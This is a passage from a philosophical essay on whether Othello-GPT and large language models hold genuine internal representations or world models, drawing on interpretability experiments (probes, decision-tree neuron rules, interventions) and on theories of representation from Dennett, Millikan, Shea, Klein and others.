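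Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that much of the network works by detecting patterns along individual lines of squares on the board. They tried to predict each unit's activity from the board with a decision tree, which applies up to four yes-or-no tests to the squares and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 units they studied in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity. One such rule might be that C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's piece and E2 holds the player's own, which makes C0 a legal move. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced these units with their decision trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the units instead.

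The network also seems to use local rules to work out the state of the board. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier finding about a unit in layer 1. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, but a player can also choose A4 to trap discs in another direction, which may leave the discs on B4 and C4 unchanged. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

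These rules don't explain everything. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues switched off the units for a particular line in positions where that line made a move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, against 8% in control positions where a different line made it legal. So in most cases, something other than those units still supported the move. Singh and colleagues also cite work on larger mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules.

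### A relay or part of a model?

The state for "D1 is theirs" could in principle be a receptor with an unusually complicated trigger. It becomes active under a certain condition and affects the output, which is all the stairs unit in the vacuum cleaner did.

This state differs from the stairs unit in how later layers use it. The stairs unit always reverses the wheels, whereas "D1 is theirs" has no fixed effect on the next move. It can help make C0 legal if E2 is mine, count against a move to D1, and make no difference to a move on the other side of the board. Later units combine it with the states of other squares to compute whether each move is legal. Sprevak said an edge detector could have this role in a larger model of a scene, and researchers have observed it in this network.

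We can trace all these effects through the weights without mentioning a board, as Krakauer and Ramsey could point out, but we would then have to repeat the whole calculation to predict the result of a new intervention. If we treat the states as standing for discs, we can predict the result from the rules of Othello, even for a board that could never occur in a game. I think this answers the job-description challenge for the states of the squares, at least in the part of the game where the network relies on them.

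### Is the state decouplable?

Whether a state counts as decoupled depends on what we take it to be decoupled from. The board is never in the input, so the network always has to act on something it can't sense. By Haugeland's standard, the network's internal states for the squares are clearly stand-ins.

But the list of moves fully determines these states, and the network receives the entire list every time it makes a prediction. It is more like a robot that can look through all its old pictures before each turn than one that keeps an estimate of its position after someone covers its camera. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't work by updating the old board after each move, because it would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as continuously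 maintaining a representation of the board, which might wrongly suggest this kind of updating.

The intervention experiments show how closely the network's internal states depend on the list of moves. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in one layer's internal state, but the next layer changed it back, and the change lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. So if a representation must be able to function without the influence of its usual causes, the network's states meet that criterion only when researchers intervene.

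### Which structure does the network use?

Each square on the board has a corresponding state in the network, and the arrangement of "mine", "yours" and "empty" matches the arrangement of the discs. The network uses this match, since its predictions change correctly when researchers change the arrangement of its states. It therefore satisfies the main condition for a structural representation of the discs' positions.

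It is less clear whether the network represents the layout of the board. Li and colleagues found that their probes tended to use neighbouring directions for neighbouring squares, in a shape somewhat like the board's grid. But an untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, and finding the shape doesn't show that the network uses it. The local rules suggest that each unit may instead have learned separately which squares make up its line.

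This resembles the difference between the robot that subtracts door numbers and the one that looks up its moves in a list. If we added a ninth column to the board, a program with the general rule would need only the positions of the new squares, but a network that recognised lines one at a time would need new units or new weights for every line that reached the new column. So Othello-GPT may have a structural representation of where the discs are without having one of how the squares fit together.

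This also explains why people who agree about the experiments can disagree about whether the network has a world model. The 2025 definition from Li and colleagues requires only that a network represent the state of the world, however it works out that state, so the evidence for local rules is no objection. If a world model must also represent how the world works, we would want to find the rule about trapping discs somewhere in the network, but researchers have mostly found many of the rule's particular consequences.

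### The board, the moves or the next token

Because the moves determine the board, a state that carries information about one also carries information about the other. Boards that can't occur in a game help to separate the two. No legal sequence of moves leads to such a board, so a state altered to match it can't be an accurate summary of any game. The network still predicts the moves that would be legal on that board. We can explain this if the state is about the position, but not if it is about the game's history.

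A third candidate is that the states are about which token may come next. Millikan's approach assigns content according to what the later layers depend on, and in this network those layers only predict the next move. But the state of one square helps determine whether many moves are legal, depending on the other squares. Shea's preference for the content that most directly explains success therefore favours the board position as the content.

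Examining the network from the inside shows only that it tracks something with 64 places, each in one of three conditions. The tests don't establish that this is an Othello position, since an identical network trained on a chemical plant's log would pass them too.

Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the force of gravity, in which one unit's activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the unit represents distance in a complicated form, or the square of the distance in a simple form. Since the force depends on the square, the second description may be more natural for the network. Egan would treat the choice of label as part of our gloss. A realist can answer that "mine" and "yours" fit the Othello network's calculation better than "black" and "white" do, whatever we find natural.

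### Errors, and a player who misses a turn

Li and colleagues caused the network to treat a white disc as black, and it made the mistakes we would expect from that error. This shows that the states can misrepresent the board. But Harding's "correct" intervention would need an error that the network made by itself.

Missed turns would be a good place to look. The list of moves doesn't record them, so the network has to infer that a player had no legal move and that the same colour plays twice. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those after a missed turn, where its error rate was more than 20 times the average. One possible reason is that the network sometimes processes the game as if the players had alternated, and so swaps "mine" and "yours" over the whole board. If so, the probe should show the swapped board in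 these cases, and swapping the two directions back should correct the prediction.

Gładziejewski's account also requires that the system can detect its own errors. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for signs of illegal moves in how far the network's activations shift from one move to the next. Their score, based on these shifts, is higher for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Illegal moves therefore leave a trace in the activations. But the researchers, not the network, calculate the score, and they haven't tested whether the network's predictions depend on the trace. On present evidence, the network fails this condition. The failure may not matter much if Facchin's smoke alarm example shows that the condition adds nothing.

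### The network as a player

From the intentional stance, we could treat Othello-GPT as a player who knows the rules, knows where the discs are and wants only to make a legal move. For the copy trained on random games, this lets us predict the set of moves it favours with hardly any errors and almost no calculation. Dennett would need little more to say that the network knows the position, even though it recognises each line separately.

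The championship copy is a less convincing player. Cao and colleagues report that in tests by Vafa and colleagues, it predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves made most of its games invalid, though it had no such trouble with the games people usually play. We could attribute knowledge of the board to it in ordinary games, but our predictions would fail when the games became unusual.

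The probes give a less negative result for the championship copy, because they recover the board with an error rate of 9.4%. A realist could take this as evidence of an imperfect model that the network doesn't always use. Someone who relies on the intentional stance alone would conclude from the inconsistent play that the network's knowledge is patchy.

### From Othello to language models

Othello-GPT is built like a language model, though it doesn't learn from ordinary text. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has claimed that the Othello work supports the conclusion that language models build world models, which he connected with a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and used it to predict moves, but argues that calling this representation a world model doesn't justify any broader conclusion. A system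 may reason well with a model it has while having no way to obtain another.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they too learned the layout of the board, with similar features in each. The original result doesn't depend on one small network. But like the original network, these models learned from lists of moves, which describe one simple world completely, whereas ordinary text describes countless situations and usually leaves out most of each one.

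In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave language models the names of places and events, and found that weighted sums of the models' activations predicted the places' coordinates and the events' dates. This was an early sign that the models held more than separate facts about each name. But simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map, and predicting locations and dates from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information to answer questions.

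We could test this by changing the model's internal state so that a probe reads Oslo's latitude for Cairo. If the model uses one state for latitude, it should then give wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Its answers should give Cairo very short days in December and long ones in June, and place it closer to the North Pole than Rome. If the model has instead stored a separate fact for each question, the change might affect only its answer about latitude, or none of its answers.

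*Agentic Large Language Models* describes this kind of intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. A word that the model was going to use later in a poem was already present in its activations. When researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the model wrote a different second line. The word wasn't yet in the text, so the state meets the stand-in condition better than the board in Othello-GPT does. If the model can also reach the same word by different phrasings, the state satisfies Ward's test for a representation that directs action, though it still represents a word and not anything the poem describes.

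### Many theories, one favourable verdict

Some philosophers think the existing evidence is already enough. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take five conditions from the leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Internal states must

- carry information about the world
- help to cause the system's behaviour
- take part in reasoning of a familiar kind
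- have a structure that mirrors what they represent
- result from a process of selection.

They cite probes of Othello-GPT as evidence for the first condition, interventions for the second, research on world models for the third, and studies of how language models represent colours and directions for the fourth. They also argue that training is a selection process of the kind the fifth condition requires.

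This is a good reason to doubt that there is any general barrier to representation in language models, but a weaker reason to say that any particular state represents something. Accounts such as Gładziejewski's require a single state to be both map-like and causally effective, whereas the evidence here is a map-like arrangement of colours in one model and a causally effective board in another. The argument is also easier to make for theories with undemanding conditions. If a state only has to carry information to represent something, language models face no special difficulty, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, but neither do untrained networks.

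They don't conclude that language models have minds. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions in language models suggestive but not decisive.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, concentrates on theories based on structural correspondence. He asks what it would take for such a correspondence to make a model's states represent the real world when its inputs, outputs and training data are all text. The difficulty is the same as with the Othello network and the chemical plant, except that a language model's text has many possible subjects.

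### Several vehicles and formats

Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in activations. Mallory argues that we shouldn't expect to find all of a network's representations in one place or one format. Directions in activation space and distances between activations can both carry content. He also distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of its activations.

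Othello-GPT illustrates several of Mallory's distinctions. The labels for the squares are nominal representations in his sense, because the relations between the labels don't match anything on the board. The vehicle for "D1 is mine" is a direction in the activations. If the network also represents the fact that C0, D1 and E2 form a line, the vehicle is most likely in the weights of the units that respond to that line. We may therefore get different answers about the network's knowledge of the discs and its knowledge of the board.

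Mallory thinks transformers are powerful partly because their attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text, compare activations with each other. A head multiplies two lists of numbers term by term and adds the results. For example, comparing (1, 2) with (3, 0) gives 3 + 0 = 3, and comparing it with (2, 2) gives 2 + 4 = 6, so the head takes more information from the second source. This kind of operation lets the network use relations between vehicles, which structural representation requires. Mallory contrasts transformers with older networks that compress everything they have read into one list and have no operation for comparing its parts.

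A language model has components that can use structural relations. To show that a particular attention head uses distances between activations as distances between cities, we would still have to change those distances and see whether the model's answers about the cities change to match.

### Simple formats and complex content

The philosopher Colin Klein accepts that language models can represent complex structures, such as causes in the world or the grammar of a sentence. But according to Sprevak and Fallon, he argues in his 2026 paper that the formats the models use to represent these structures are remarkably simple compared with ours.

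Klein's earlier paper, *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), puts the contrast in terms of computation. Klein argues that a transformer supports linear formats at best, whereas cognitive science suggests that people use what he calls "supralinear" formats for language. "Linear" here describes how complicated a format the system can process, not whether a probe uses weighted sums. He concludes that language models are models of the text they learned from, not of human linguistic ability. He intends this as a positive account of what they do, and he draws on work about how transformers reproduce the results of step-by-step machines.

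A light switch shows how this is possible. Suppose the light is off at first and we have a list of the times someone pressed the switch. A step-by-step machine would keep a record of whether the light is on and reverse it at each press. We could also count all the presses at once and check whether the total is odd. Both methods give the right answer, but the second never goes through the light's intermediate states. Othello-GPT must also take some kind of shortcut, because it has far fewer layers than a game has moves.

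Klein's claim is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. A list of 64 conditions is a very simple format, but it can represent a position that took 40 moves to produce. The claim does mean that we can't infer a complex format from complex content alone. A model may correctly describe who is descended from whom without having an internal state shaped like a family tree.

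### Models that work only some of the time

Othello-GPT depends on its internal board more at some stages of a game than at others. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer in which the network's legal moves were correct. Early in the game, the board was usually readable in an earlier layer, as we would expect if the network used it to find the moves. From around move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

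One explanation is that the end of a game is easier. Few empty squares are left, and most are surrounded by discs, so any given empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. The network may be able to rely on rules of thumb about empty squares without computing who owns every disc. The network's internal board also becomes less accurate towards the end, perhaps because it is no longer needed.

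But the network still uses the board. When Nanda and colleagues changed the state of a disc after move 30, the predictions shifted to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the change. They suggest that the network has more than one circuit for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to improve it.

The board is only a partial world model, since rules of thumb seem to produce some of the moves. The championship copy may have a local world model, since it handles ordinary games but not unusual ones. A model can be both partial and local. We can test how partial it is by intervening on it and measuring how much of the output changes, then repeat the experiment in new situations to find out how local it is.

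We can still ask yes-or-no questions about such a network, but they have to be more specific. For the copy trained on random games, we can ask whether the state of D1 affects the prediction of C0 at move 20 as the rules require, and an intervention can give a clear answer. "Does the network have a world model?" combines thousands of such questions, and their answers may differ. Dennett could accept that having a world model is a matter of degree, just as the bars are more or less visible depending on the noise. A realist can say there is a fact about each case, even if no single fact covers them all.

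The same is probably true of language models. A model might use an internal state that encodes latitude to answer a question about daylight, a memorised sentence to answer one about the weather, and a mixture of the two to say which of two cities is further north. Changing that state would then alter the first answer, leave the second as it was, and alter the third only some of the time.
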